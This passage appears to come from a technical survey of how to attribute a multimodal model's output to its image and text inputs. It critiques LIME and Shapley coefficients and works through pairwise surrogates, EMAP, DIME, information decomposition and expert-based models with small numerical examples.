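Only odd numbers appear in the formula. Suppose each unit is recorded as +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent. Any model's output can then be written as a sum of products of these numbers, each multiplied by a constant. Switching on a whole group changes every member from −1 to +1. A product of two members stays the same because both signs change, while a product of three changes sign. Interactions between pairs therefore cancel, but those among three or five units do not, and the coefficients contain no information about them.

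The sum can also be too large. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three patches are visible, and 0 otherwise. Showing a patch changes the output only when exactly one of the other two is visible, which happens half the time, so each coefficient is 0.5. The coefficients total 1.5, although the output never exceeds 1. If the output is instead 1 when at least five of nine patches are visible, the total is 2.46.

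Choosing the scores by a method other than LIME would not solve this. In a model that needs two units, adding either one alone to an empty input has no effect, but adding both has an effect of 1. To give the right effect for every subset, the two scores would each have to be 0 and also sum to 1. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) study this kind of error for neural networks that compute their output as a sum of contributions from single features. For functions that multiply features together, they calculated the smallest possible total error over all subsets and found that it grew exponentially with the number of features. The number of subsets also doubles with each added feature, so the error for a typical subset may not grow nearly as fast. They also proved that scores for groups of features can reduce the error to zero if the groups match the products in the function.

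### Different models with the same coefficients

A more complicated formula than a sum might seem able to recover the lost information. The following argument rules this out for any formula:

1. An input with K units has 2^K possible masks, so the model's behaviour on them consists of 2^K outputs.
2. The surrogate has only K + 1 numbers, an intercept and K coefficients.
3. For a given set of masks and weights, each of these numbers is a weighted sum of the outputs.
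4. An aggregation formula uses only the surrogate's numbers.

With two or more units, there are more outputs than weighted sums. Because the sums are linear in the outputs, some outputs can always be changed without changing any of the sums. Different models can therefore have the same surrogate, and any formula that computes modality scores from the surrogate gives them the same scores. This matters only if the models use the modalities differently, which is possible even with one image unit and one text unit.

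| Model | Neither | Image only | Text only | Both | Coefficients (image, text) | R² | Fall when the image is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | 0.67 | 1 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | 0.67 | 0 |
| Half each | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Exactly one present | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | −1 |

All the coefficients are for a wide kernel. The first three models have the same pair of coefficients, so any formula based on the coefficients must give the image the same score in each. Yet removing the image eliminates the output in one model, leaves it unchanged in another and halves it in the third. The model in the last row responds to every change in its input, but both its coefficients are zero. For example, removing the image from the full input raises its output from 0 to 1.

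The intercepts of the first three models do differ, at −¼, ¼ and 0. With only two units, a user who knew the intercept, the coefficients and the output for the intact input could work out all four outputs. This no longer works with four units. Suppose the photograph has an umbrella patch and a towel patch, and the text contains the words "umbrella" and "towel". Compare two models:

- The separate model adds ½ if both patches are visible and ½ if both words are present.
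- The matching model adds ½ if the umbrella patch and the word "umbrella" are both present, and ½ if the towel patch and the word "towel" are.

Removing the photograph lowers the separate model's output from 1 to ½ and the matching model's from 1 to 0. Yet with a wide kernel, all four LIME coefficients are 0.25 for both models, as are the Shapley values. The intercepts are also the same, as are the outputs for the intact and fully masked inputs. LIME gives the same results for both models because swapping the towel patch and the word "umbrella" turns the separate model into the matching model, and LIME's sampling and kernel treat all units alike.

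In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a related result for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which averages a model's gradients between a baseline and the input. Both methods' scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline value. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, models with the same scores can respond very differently to a small change in a feature. A user who relies on the scores alone therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether raising the feature would raise the output. The theorem does not cover LIME, whose coefficients need not add up in this way, and it assumes that features take more than a few values, which the entries of a mask do not.

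Both impossibility results concern the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on eight standard data sets, so the problem isn't limited to models built to defeat an explainer. The models in the table are ordinary too. A question answering model has to match words to parts of a photograph, and a caption often repeats what its picture shows. The sum will still be close to right if a model is nearly additive, so it would help to know which models are close to additive.

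Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. A single query with the photograph masked shows what happens without it. Four queries fill a whole row of the table, and methods that treat each modality as one player in a two-player game start from these four outputs.

### Checking how well the surrogate fits

LIME already returns R², which is a natural warning sign because it falls in the cases where the sum goes wrong. If R² is 1 over all possible masks, the model is additive and the sum is exact. For a model that responds only when all p units are present, R² with a wide kernel is p/(2^p − 1), or 0.43 for three units and 0.27 for four.

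A low R² shows that the surrogate has missed something, but it doesn't identify what was missed. R² is 0.67 when the model needs both the image and the text, and it is also 0.67 when either one is enough. The image's sum is ½ in both cases, which is too low in one and too high in the other, so the user cannot work out from R² how to correct it. R² is also 0.67 for both the separate model and the matching model.

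Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) write in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that they know of no LIME implementation that sets aside samples for testing, so the surrogate can overfit. Even if the outputs were pure noise, a linear fit with 58 units would have an average R² of about 0.06 with 1,000 masks and 0.39 with the 150 that Xplique draws by default. Testing the surrogate on a few hundred new masks would remove this upward bias in R².

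In 2021, Kumar and colleagues proposed a similar measure for Shapley values, the Shapley residual, which measures how far a model departs from additivity. Calculating it exactly for a language model with a large vocabulary requires too much computation, so *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) estimates interactions between pairs instead.

### Changing the kernel

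The coefficients in the table depend on the kernel. With just two units, LIME's default kernel gives roughly the leave-one-out effects. These are both 1 if the model needs both units, both 0 if either unit suffices, and both ½ if each unit contributes half. A user who tried both kernels could tell these models apart.

But a narrow kernel can also miss features the model uses. If the model needs only one of two umbrella patches, and either will do, a very narrow kernel gives both a coefficient of zero, as it would if the model ignored the photograph. A wide kernel gives each patch a coefficient of ½.

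Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a "no free lunch" theorem. They describe LIME, SHAP and several other methods as approximating the black box over different neighbourhoods of the input. If an explanation is accurate over one neighbourhood, there is always another where its largest error is at least as great as the largest error of the best surrogate of the same type over all inputs. For the model that needs both units, the best linear surrogate has a largest error of 0.25, because every linear formula misses at least one of the four outputs by at least that much. The theorem is a reason to choose a neighbourhood that suits the question, but it does not imply that all neighbourhoods are equally useful.

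Combining several kernels does not always help either. The separate model and the matching model have identical coefficients at every width, because the kernel depends only on how many units are missing. Narrow kernels also need more samples. Halving the default width raises the exponential factor in Garreau and Mardaoui's sampling guarantee from e^64 to e^256, and the guarantee in *GLIME* (2023) contains the same factor.

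One could instead change the probability of keeping a unit. Marichal and Mathonet show that when each unit is kept with probability 1/2, the average joint effects of all possible groups together contain only half of the information about a model, because interactions among even numbers of units cancel. With almost any other probabilities, these effects determine the model up to a constant. But this requires an effect for each of the 2^K − 1 groups, which is impractical with 58 units.

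### Adding product terms

A more direct remedy is to give the surrogate a term for each pair of units. With one image unit and one text unit, it becomes

output = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + b₁₂z₁z₂

The product z₁z₂ is 1 only when both units are present. The new coefficient b₁₂ is 1 if the model requires both units, −1 if either suffices, 0 if each contributes half, and −2 if exactly one must be present. The surrogate predicts that removing the image lowers the output by b₁ + b₁₂, which is correct for all four models. With more units, the predicted drop is the sum of the image units' own coefficients and every pair coefficient that involves at least one image unit. This is exact if the model has no interactions among three or more units.

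Pairwise terms add many coefficients to the surrogate. The beach example has 58 units and 1,653 pairs, so the full surrogate has 1,712 coefficients to estimate, more than the 1,000 masks that LIME draws by default for an image. Only 400 of the pairs combine a superpixel with a word. Keeping only those pairs reduces the total to 459 coefficients but drops the interactions within the photograph.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, fitted a surrogate with pair terms to CLIP. Their method, FIxLIP, keeps each unit of the input with a chosen probability. At 0.5 it is the wide-kernel fit with pairs added, and at 0.7 it concentrates on inputs that are more nearly intact. They also show that, at 0.5, a unit's coefficient in the ordinary surrogate without pairs equals its own term plus half of every pair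 term that includes it. If a model needs both of two units, each unit's own term is 0 and the pair term is 1. If either unit suffices, each unit's own term is 1 and the pair term is −1. The ordinary coefficients are therefore ½ in both cases.

One version of CLIP divides an image into 196 patches. With a text of 30 tokens, that makes 226 units and 25,425 possible pairs. The researchers used up to about two million outputs for each explanation. This was practical because CLIP processes images and texts separately, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts can be combined into a million outputs. A model that mixes the two from the start would need a separate run for each combination. For large inputs, the researchers suggest fitting pairs only among the 72 most important units, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This could miss a unit that matters only in combination with others, because its individual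 coefficient may be zero.

In one test, Baniecki and colleagues joined four photographs into one image and paired it with a text naming up to four of the objects. An explanation scored well if it linked each word positively to its own photograph and negatively to the others. With four objects, ordinary Banzhaf values scored 0.35, compared with 0.25 expected by chance, and FIxLIP scored 0.83 at a probability of 0.5. The test favours methods with pair terms, because a single score for a patch cannot show which word it goes with. XCLIP, which estimates only pairs between image and text, scored 0.92. But it did poorly when the researchers used each explanation to pick the units whose removal would most change the output. They attribute this to its lack of terms for single units and for pairs within a modality.

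Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, also estimate only pairs between image and text, but without fitting a surrogate. For a patch and a word, they start from a random set of other units and compute

(output with both) − (output with the patch) − (output with the word) + (output with neither).

They average this over many random sets, which gives a table with one entry for each patch-word pair. They call positive entries synergistic and negative ones suppressive. A negative entry can also mean redundancy. If either the patch or the word is enough on its own, the entry is −1, although neither suppresses the other.

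The number of queries grows with the product of the numbers of random sets, patches and words. For the beach example, with the 128 sets that Wang and Wang use, that product is 51,200. On a laptop, an explanation of ViLT, a fairly small question answering model, took 70 seconds with 128 sets and 17.5 seconds with 32.

Wang and Wang's main summary is the share of the sum of absolute values that comes from positive entries. Averaged over 500 examples, it was 0.515 for ViLT on everyday photographs and 0.517 for a model that diagnoses rare genetic diseases from faces. For CLIP it was 0.558 and 0.537 on two sets of captioned photographs. These averages are weak evidence for Wang and Wang's interpretation that the differences reflect how the models reason, because errors scattered evenly around zero would produce a share of 0.5. Comparisons on the same photograph seem more informative. For a baby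 holding a banana, the share was 0.57 with the correct caption and 0.47 with one that mentioned a watermelon, and the entries for "watermelon" were strongly negative over the banana.

How the sets are sampled also affects what the entries mean. Wang and Wang define the entries as Shapley interactions and describe sampling balanced across set sizes. But their printed algorithm draws sets uniformly, which would estimate Banzhaf interactions. Suppose a model needs the word "umbrellas" and all p patches of an umbrella. The Banzhaf interaction of the word with each patch is 1/2^(p−1), so the total over the patches is p/2^(p−1), which shrinks as p grows, just as the sum of ordinary coefficients did. The Shapley interactions are 1/p each, so they total 1 whatever p is.

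Adding pair terms lets a surrogate represent interactions between two units, but not among three or more. For three units, a surrogate with all pair terms has seven coefficients, including the intercept, while the model has eight outputs, one for each combination of units present or absent. Different models can therefore still share one surrogate. Baniecki and colleagues name interactions among more than two units as future work, as do Wang and Wang.

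### Requiring a score to follow removal

Agarwal (2025) argues in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* that researchers should stop explaining each modality of a multimodal model in isolation. In one example, a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical note. A heat map over the lungs and a highlighted "cough" both look plausible, even if the model ignored the X-ray.

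He proposes that an explanation should change when a modality is removed, at least in proportion to the change in the output. Let Δf be the absolute change in the output when a neutral input such as a blank image replaces the modality, and let ΔE be the change in that modality's part of the explanation. The requirement is that there are constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0 such that, for all inputs,

ΔE ≥ αΔf − β

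This detects an explanation that omits a dependence. For the model that responds when exactly one unit is present, removing the image changes the output by 1. With a wide kernel, LIME's coefficient for the image is zero both before and after the image is blanked, so ΔE = 0. The explanation fails if β is zero or any value smaller than α.

However, the constants have to be fixed in advance. If the output is a probability, Δf is at most 1, so any explanation meets the requirement with α = β = 1.

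The inequality also sets only a minimum for ΔE, so it doesn't stop an explanation from overstating a modality's role. Agarwal writes that it prevents "overstating or understating a modality's role", and that ΔE should be close to zero when Δf is. But if a model ignores the image, Δf is zero and the right-hand side is −β, so every possible ΔE passes. An explanation could attribute the whole prediction to the X-ray and still satisfy the requirement. The noisy coefficients that gave an unused photograph 42% of the absolute total could also satisfy it.

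Adding an upper limit, such as ΔE ≤ γΔf + δ, would close this gap, but LIME's coefficients could not meet a strict one. The image's coefficient is ½ both when the model needs both the image and the text and when either one is enough. In the second case Δf is zero, so δ would have to be at least ½.

It is also debatable whether a score of ½ is too high there. The model does use the image when the text is missing, which matters to someone worried about lost inputs. A cap based on removal from the intact input would rule out any score that reflects such backup evidence.

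Agarwal's separate test of faithfulness does detect overstatement. It requires the output to stay nearly the same when only the highlighted parts of a modality are kept, and to change substantially when only those parts are removed. If the model ignores the X-ray, an explanation that highlights the lungs fails because removing them changes nothing. But an explanation that correctly highlights nothing in the X-ray also fails, because there is nothing to remove and so the output cannot change. The test would need an exception for modalities the model does not use, which could be identified by measuring Δf.

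## Splitting the model before explaining it

A superpixel's LIME coefficient mixes the superpixel's own effect with its effect in combination with the words, and no later calculation can fully separate the two. Another approach first splits the model's output into what each modality contributes alone and what arises only from their combination, then explains each part.

### EMAP and the closest additive model

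Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, used such a split to test whether a model's accuracy depends on combining image and text. They call a model additive if its output is a text score plus an image score:

f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)

An additive model can use both the photograph and the question heavily. But a given photograph always adds the same amount to an answer's score, whatever the question, so an umbrella in the photograph cannot affect the score only when the question is about umbrellas.

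Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection), finds the additive model closest to a given black box. It takes N examples from a test set and runs the black box on all N² pairs of a text and an image, including pairs that do not belong together. The additive score for example i is then

(mean output for text i over all images) + (mean output for image i over all texts) − (mean output over all pairs).

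Subtracting the last term corrects for counting the overall average twice. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive scores have a smaller total squared error over the N² pairs. The method requires no training.

A user then compares the accuracy of the black box with that of its additive version. Hessel and Lee first tried this on tasks that should require interactions. In one, the correct label depended on the dot product of an artificial "image" and "text". A neural network's accuracy on this task fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On balanced visual question answering data, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. Its additive version was still of some use, since always giving the most common answer scored only 23.4%.

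They then tested seven tasks based on social media posts, such as recognising a tweet's sentiment. In six of them, the additive version performed almost as well as the original. On one sentiment task, the best model scored 80.9%, against 76.1% for a linear model, which cannot represent interactions between picture and text. The additive version of the best model still scored 80.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from handling each modality better on its own rather than from those interactions.

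These results concern particular models and data sets, so unchanged accuracy does not prove that a task needs no interactions. A better model might benefit from them. For a single example, a user can compare the original score with the additive one, and Hessel and Lee suggest looking for cases where the predicted label changes. In the seventh task, which asked how a tweet's text relates to its picture, the label changed in 14.5% of cases. This comparison identifies tweets where the interaction mattered, but not the words or patches involved. If the label stays the same, there may still be an interaction too small to change it.

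### DIME's three parts

Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DIME*, applied the same projection to single predictions and combined it with LIME. Their method writes the model's score for an answer as

M(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₁₂(x₁, x₂)

For the beach example, x₁ is the photograph and x₂ is the question. The terms g₁ and g₂ are the unimodal contributions, and g₁₂ is the multimodal interaction. Many splits would satisfy this equation alone, because one could move any part of g₁ into g₁₂. DIME therefore also requires the interaction to average out:

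E₁[g₁₂] = 0 for every question, and E₂[g₁₂] = 0 for every photograph

Here E₁ is the average over photographs and E₂ the average over questions. The unimodal part and the interaction are then

UC = E₁[M] + E₂[M] − E₁E₂[M]

MI = M − UC

Averaging M over photographs removes g₁₂ and leaves g₂(x₂) plus the mean of g₁. Averaging over questions leaves g₁(x₁) plus the mean of g₂. The last term of UC subtracts both means, which leaves g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂). Only one g₁₂ meets the conditions, but a constant can still move between g₁ and g₂.

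DIME estimates the averages from N inputs, including the one being explained, by recombining their photographs and questions as EMAP does. It uses logits, so the interaction it computes may differ in size from one measured in probabilities.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose the sample has only two inputs. One is the beach photograph with its question about umbrellas, and the other is a photograph of two dogs with the question "What colour is the sky?" The model's scores for the answer "2" are:

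| | "How many red umbrellas are on this beach?" | "What colour is the sky?" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of umbrellas | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Photograph of dogs | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 2 |

For the original pair, the unimodal part is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, and the interaction is 6 − 5 = 1. The same calculation gives interactions of −1 for the two mismatched pairs and 1 for the dogs with the sky question, so every row and column of interactions sums to zero.

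The usual measure of interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the separate effects. Here, that is 6 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 4. With two inputs, DIME's interaction is a quarter of this because DIME measures each score against averages rather than a fixed starting point.

DIME's split can distinguish models that get the same coefficients from LIME. With a wide kernel, LIME gives an image patch and a word coefficients of ½ each, whether the model needs both or either is enough. If DIME computes the split from this input and a second one that contains neither the patch nor the word, the interaction is ¼ when the model needs both and −¼ when either is enough.

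### Four explanations of one prediction

DIME next runs LIME on the unimodal part and on the interaction, changing one modality at a time. For the beach example, this gives four lists of coefficients: the superpixels' effects on the unimodal part and on the interaction, and the words' effects on each.

DIME has to recalculate the split for every masked photograph. Suppose hiding the umbrellas lowers the score for the umbrella question from 6 to 2 and leaves the score for the sky question at 0. The unimodal part is now 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, and the interaction is 0. DIME therefore assigns 3 points of the 4-point drop to the unimodal part and 1 to the interaction.

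Most of that drop should arguably count as interaction, since the umbrellas mattered for only one of the two questions. The sample is too small to show this, because the umbrella question is half of the sample it is compared against. If there were 100 inputs and the umbrellas had no effect on the other 99 questions, DIME would assign about 3.92 of the 4 to the interaction.

With the same masks, DIME's two coefficients for a superpixel add up to its ordinary LIME coefficient with the question held fixed, because LIME's coefficients are linear in the model.

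In an example from Lyu and colleagues, LXMERT answers "glass" to the question "What is the table made of?" Ordinary LIME highlights parts of the glass table and a bottle. DIME's unimodal explanation highlights the bottle, a wine glass and the table, all of which make "glass" more likely whatever the question is. Its interaction explanation highlights only the table. A user who saw only the ordinary explanation might wonder whether the model had found the right object.

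### Checking DIME against known answers

Lyu and colleagues first tested DIME on artificial data with two modalities, each a list of ten random numbers. The label depended on whether the sum of all 20 numbers plus the dot product of the lists was positive. For the first list, the correct unimodal explanation is the numbers themselves, and the correct interaction explanation is each number times its partner in the second list. The researchers trained a small neural network on this task to 97.3% accuracy and explained 1,000 of its predictions. The table shows how well the explanations of the first list correlated with the correct ones.

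| Correct explanation | Ordinary LIME | DIME, unimodal | DIME, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimodal | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Interaction | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that ordinary LIME explains neither part accurately. But even a perfect explanation of the whole score would have produced nearly the same correlations. Let aⱼ be a number in the first list and bⱼ its partner. When LIME holds the second list fixed, the total contribution of aⱼ is

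aⱼ + aⱼbⱼ

The numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Both terms therefore have variance 1, and their covariance is E[aⱼ²]E[bⱼ] = 0. Their sum has variance 2, so its correlation with either term is

1 / √2 ≈ 0.71

LIME's correlations of 0.70 and 0.63 are close to this. They may fall short because each was computed over only ten numbers and because the network doesn't perfectly match the rule that generated the labels. The experiment shows that DIME can separate two effects that LIME correctly reports as one.

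The artificial data also suit DIME unusually well. The two lists are independent, so a recombined pair is as natural as an original one. The "correct" unimodal explanation depends on the numbers having mean zero. If the second list's numbers averaged −1, the mean of aⱼ + aⱼbⱼ over that list would be zero, and DIME would assign the first list's whole effect to the interaction, although the rule for the label had not changed.

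### Swapped questions and human judgements

For more realistic models, nobody knows the correct split, so Lyu and colleagues instead replaced the question with another about the same image and checked which explanations changed. They used 100 examples from each of two data sets and measured the cosine distance between the image explanations before and after the swap, where 0 means the relative weights did not change.

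| Data set and model | Change in unimodal explanation | Change in interaction explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (computer-generated shapes), MDETR | 0.005 | 0.295 |
| VQA 2.0 (photographs), LXMERT | 0.001 | 0.808 |

The stable unimodal explanations are weak evidence because the method nearly guarantees them. DIME computes the photograph's unimodal part by averaging over many questions, so replacing one question can hardly change it. The test is still a useful check on the program, and the large changes in the interaction explanation do show that LXMERT's use of the image depended on the question.

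MDETR answers 99.7% of CLEVR questions correctly, and most of them cannot be answered without the image. As expected, the interaction explanations had larger coefficients than the unimodal ones. For the image, the top five interaction coefficients were on average more than four times as large as the top five unimodal ones. For the text, the unimodal coefficients were still about 60% as large as the interaction coefficients, perhaps because a question's wording indicates whether the answer is a colour, a number or "yes".

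Five people with some knowledge of machine learning also judged 52 of LXMERT's predictions. For each, they decided whether the text alone, the image alone, the interaction, or a mixture of unimodal and interaction effects had mattered most. They first saw ordinary LIME explanations and then DIME's.

| | LIME | DIME |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 2.23 | 3.77 |
| Agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.18 | 0.57 |

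Participants were more confident and agreed more with each other with DIME than with LIME, but the study could not establish whether their answers were correct. They always saw LIME first, so part of the increase may come from seeing the same example twice. The task also favoured DIME, because participants had to sort predictions into categories that DIME displays separately and LIME does not. It is still a reasonable test for someone who wants to distinguish those categories.

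Lyu and colleagues also used the explanations to look for faults in LXMERT. They could classify the model's behaviour in 118 of 140 cases, and in 69 of these the interaction explanation covered all the parts of the image needed for the answer. In eight cases the model had identified a wrong object that shared the property in question. For example, it answered a question about the colour of a dog's paws using a white cat nearby.

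### The choice of other inputs

DIME's results depend on which other inputs are in the sample. In the two-by-two example, suppose the second question is "How many dogs are on this beach?" instead of the one about the sky:

| | "How many red umbrellas are on this beach?" | "How many dogs are on this beach?" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of umbrellas | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Photograph of dogs | 2 | 6 | 4 |
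| Mean | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The unimodal part is now 4 + 4 − 4 = 4, and the interaction is 2. With the sky question in the sample, they were 5 and 1, although the model, the beach photograph and the umbrella question were the same. Both results are correct for their samples. When every question in the sample asks for a number, the words "How many" do not raise the score of "2" above the average, so they do not count toward the umbrella question's contribution.

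A user could choose the sample deliberately. Comparing the umbrella question only with other counting questions isolates what is specific to umbrellas. Using a broader sample also includes the effect of asking for a number. A DIME explanation is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which inputs were in its sample.

Many of the recombined pairs are also unnatural. Most questions in a visual question answering data set make no sense for a randomly chosen photograph, and a medical model might receive a child's X-ray with notes about an elderly patient. The averages therefore partly reflect the model's outputs for nonsensical pairs. Still, every photograph and sentence is intact, which is an advantage over grey patches and missing words.

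Averaging only over photographs that suit the question would give the question credit for something in the image, since photographs that suit a question about umbrellas usually contain umbrellas. Hessel and Lee cite earlier work by Friedman and by Hooker that recommends averaging over all images for this kind of projection. Neither choice works well when the modalities are closely related, as a photograph and its caption are.

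### Cost and remaining limits

With N inputs, the full table takes N² runs of the model. If DIME recalculated it for every masked photograph and every masked question, 100 inputs and 1,000 masks per modality would require 20 million runs. Lyu and colleagues avoid most of these by storing the table. They then run the model on each masked photograph with the N questions, and on each masked question with the N photographs. This takes 2 × 1,000 × 100 = 200,000 runs, plus 10,000 for the table, which other explanations can reuse. Ordinary LIME would take 2,000 runs for the two modalities together. Qin and colleagues counted about 181,000 runs per DIME explanation for CLIP and 264,000 for LXMERT.

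A smaller sample needs fewer model runs but makes the averages noisier and moves more of the interaction into the unimodal part. With three modalities, the table needs N³ runs, which is one million for 100 inputs, and each mask needs another 10,000. The split also becomes harder to interpret because it has three unimodal parts, three interactions between pairs and one among all three. Lyu and colleagues tested DIME only on two modalities.

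The model must also return a continuous score for each answer. When Lyu and colleagues tried DIME on a model that returned only its chosen answer, most explanations were meaningless because masking rarely changed the answer.

DIME explains each part with an ordinary linear surrogate, so its coefficients still depend on how the segmentation divides an object. The interaction explanation for the photograph may highlight an umbrella and the one for the question may highlight "red", but neither has a coefficient for the pair. Adding the two sets of coefficients can count the same interaction twice, as it can with separate LIME runs for each modality.

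### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

An interaction in DIME's sense can arise because two inputs complement each other or because they repeat each other. Research on partial information decomposition treats these as separate quantities. It starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing an input reduces uncertainty about the answer, and divides the total into four parts:

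- redundant information (R), which either modality provides
- unique information from the first modality (U₁)
- unique information from the second modality (U₂)
- synergistic information (S), which only the two together provide

*Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) gives the standard equations, where I is mutual information:

I(both; answer) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

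I(first; answer) = R + U₁

I(second; answer) = R + U₂

*Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) points out that three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Suppose a model answers "yes" only if a certain patch and a certain word are both present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. Together, the patch and the word provide 0.81 bits of information about the answer, and each alone provides 0.31. One solution has 0.31 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.50 bits of synergy. Another has no redundancy, 0.31 bits of unique information from each input and 0.19 bits of synergy.

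Choosing between the solutions requires a further definition. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) uses one from Bertschinger and colleagues. It considers all joint distributions in which each input, taken separately, has the same relation to the answer as before. Synergy is the amount by which the actual total information exceeds the smallest total among these distributions. For the patch and the word, this gives the first solution. Its 0.31 bits of redundancy are a little odd, because the two inputs are independent, so redundancy in this sense does not always mean that the image and the text show the same thing.

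Xiu and colleagues applied this definition to 26 vision-language models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran each model with both inputs, then with noise in place of its internal representation of the image or the text. An additional neural network estimated the four quantities from the resulting answer probabilities. Redundancy and unique visual information were consistently small. Synergy was high on the two data sets that test general visual reasoning and whether an object is in the image. It was lower on the other two, one of which is medical, and on both of these the models relied more on unique language information.

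These figures describe a model's behaviour over a whole data set and do not explain individual answers. The method leaves the model unchanged, but it needs access to the model's internal representations and enough examples to train the estimator. Amit and colleagues avoid training an estimator by sorting the representations into clusters, but Xiu and colleagues warn that clustering can affect the estimates.

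The decomposition can also describe a data set without a multimodal model. *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (2025) estimated that in a data set combining vision and touch, vision provided 10.90 units of unique information and touch provided none, with 0.82 units of redundancy and 0.58 of synergy. A low score for touch would be expected on this data set, and would not mean that a model was wrong to make little use of touch.

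### Models with separate experts

Some researchers build the distinction into the model itself. According to the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), one motivation was that a sarcasm detector scored about 89% when text and other signals were redundant but only about 24% when the sarcasm emerged from their combination.

*I2MoE* (Xin, Yun and colleagues, 2025) trains four subnetworks, called experts. Two handle the information unique to each modality, one handles synergy and one handles redundancy. During training, one modality at a time is replaced with random numbers. The redundancy expert learns to keep its output the same whichever modality is replaced, and the synergy expert learns to change its output in both cases. Each expert for unique information should change its output only when its own modality is replaced. Another network assigns each expert a weight for each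 input, and the prediction is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs.

The weights explain each prediction with almost no extra computation. However, every expert receives both modalities, and only the training objective discourages the text expert from using the image, so a large weight for that expert does not prove that the text alone determined the answer.

I2MoE also compresses each modality into a single vector, so it cannot identify the patches and words involved. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) extend it to individual patches and words with FL-I2MoE, described in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*. They keep existing image and text encoders fixed and train new layers with the experts on top. For each expert, they use the network's gradients and attention weights to find the most important patches and words, then mask these in different combinations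 to score pairs.

The synergy score is the average interaction between a patch and a word. The redundancy score is meant to be high when either is nearly enough alone. For each set of other features left visible, Kim and colleagues record the gain in output from adding the patch, the word or both. Let A be the larger of the two single gains and B the joint gain. Averaging over the sets, the score is

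mean of max(0, min(A, B)) / (1 + mean of |B − A|)

The table applies both scores to four simple models, with all other features masked.

| Model | Synergy score | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both patch and word | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough | −1 | 1 |
| Each contributes half | 0 | 0.33 |
| Uses only the patch | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. A useful patch paired with a useless word counts as fully redundant, because the formula uses only the larger single gain. Restricting the pairs to features with high importance for the redundancy expert should make such cases rarer. Using the smaller single gain in the numerator would rule them out.

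Kim and colleagues tested the scores by masking the highest-ranked 5% of pairs and comparing the result with masking random pairs of important features. On a task of predicting film genres from posters and plot summaries, performance fell from 0.679 to 0.560 for the top synergy pairs and to 0.570 for random ones. For redundancy, it fell to 0.593 for the top pairs and 0.614 for random ones. Most of the drop therefore came from masking important features, and the choice of pairs added little. On a hate speech task, masking the top synergy pairs reduced accuracy no more than masking random pairs did (0.6798 against 0.6796). These tests used one trained model per data set and only four random sets of other features per pair, so small differences could be noise.

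FL-I2MoE is an option for someone who is building a model and can train its final layers. To use it on an existing question answering system, a developer would have to replace the layers that combine image and text, and the explanations would then describe the new model.

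## Removing whole modalities instead of pieces

A user who wants one score for the photograph and one for the question can leave both modalities whole. Each modality then becomes a single player in a two-player game, and the explainer needs four queries: one with both modalities, one with each alone and one with neither. Suppose the model gives the answer "2" these probabilities:

| | Without the question | With the question |
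|---|---|---|
| Without the photograph | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| With the photograph | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The photograph adds nothing if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes after the question, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The question adds 0.35 if it comes first and 0.85 if it comes second, so its value is 0.60. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.85.

M modalities can be kept or removed in 2^M combinations, so the explainer needs eight queries for three modalities and 32 for five, whereas LIME draws 1,000 masks for a single photograph. Because the explainer tests every combination, the scores have no sampling error, provided the model always gives the same output for the same input. The segmentation doesn't affect the scores either, since all the superpixels are kept or removed together.

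### Unit sums, group values and Owen values

The earlier example model outputs 1 if the word "umbrellas" and all p superpixels of an umbrella are present, and 0 otherwise. Shapley values can be used to score the photograph in at least three ways, which give different results.

One way to score the photograph is to add up the Shapley values of its units. Each of the p + 1 necessary units gets 1/(p + 1), as before, and p of them are in the photograph, so its total is p/(p + 1).

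The group value instead treats each modality as one player. The modality added last raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Averaged over the two possible orders, the photograph and the question get 1/2 each, however many superpixels the umbrella covers.

The Owen value shares a group's value among its members. It averages over orders that keep each modality together, which the explainer generates by shuffling the modalities and then the units within each. The word gets the credit when the question comes last, and whichever of the umbrella's superpixels comes last gets it when the photograph does. Each case covers half the orders, so the word's Owen value is 1/2 and each of the umbrella's p superpixels gets 1/(2p).

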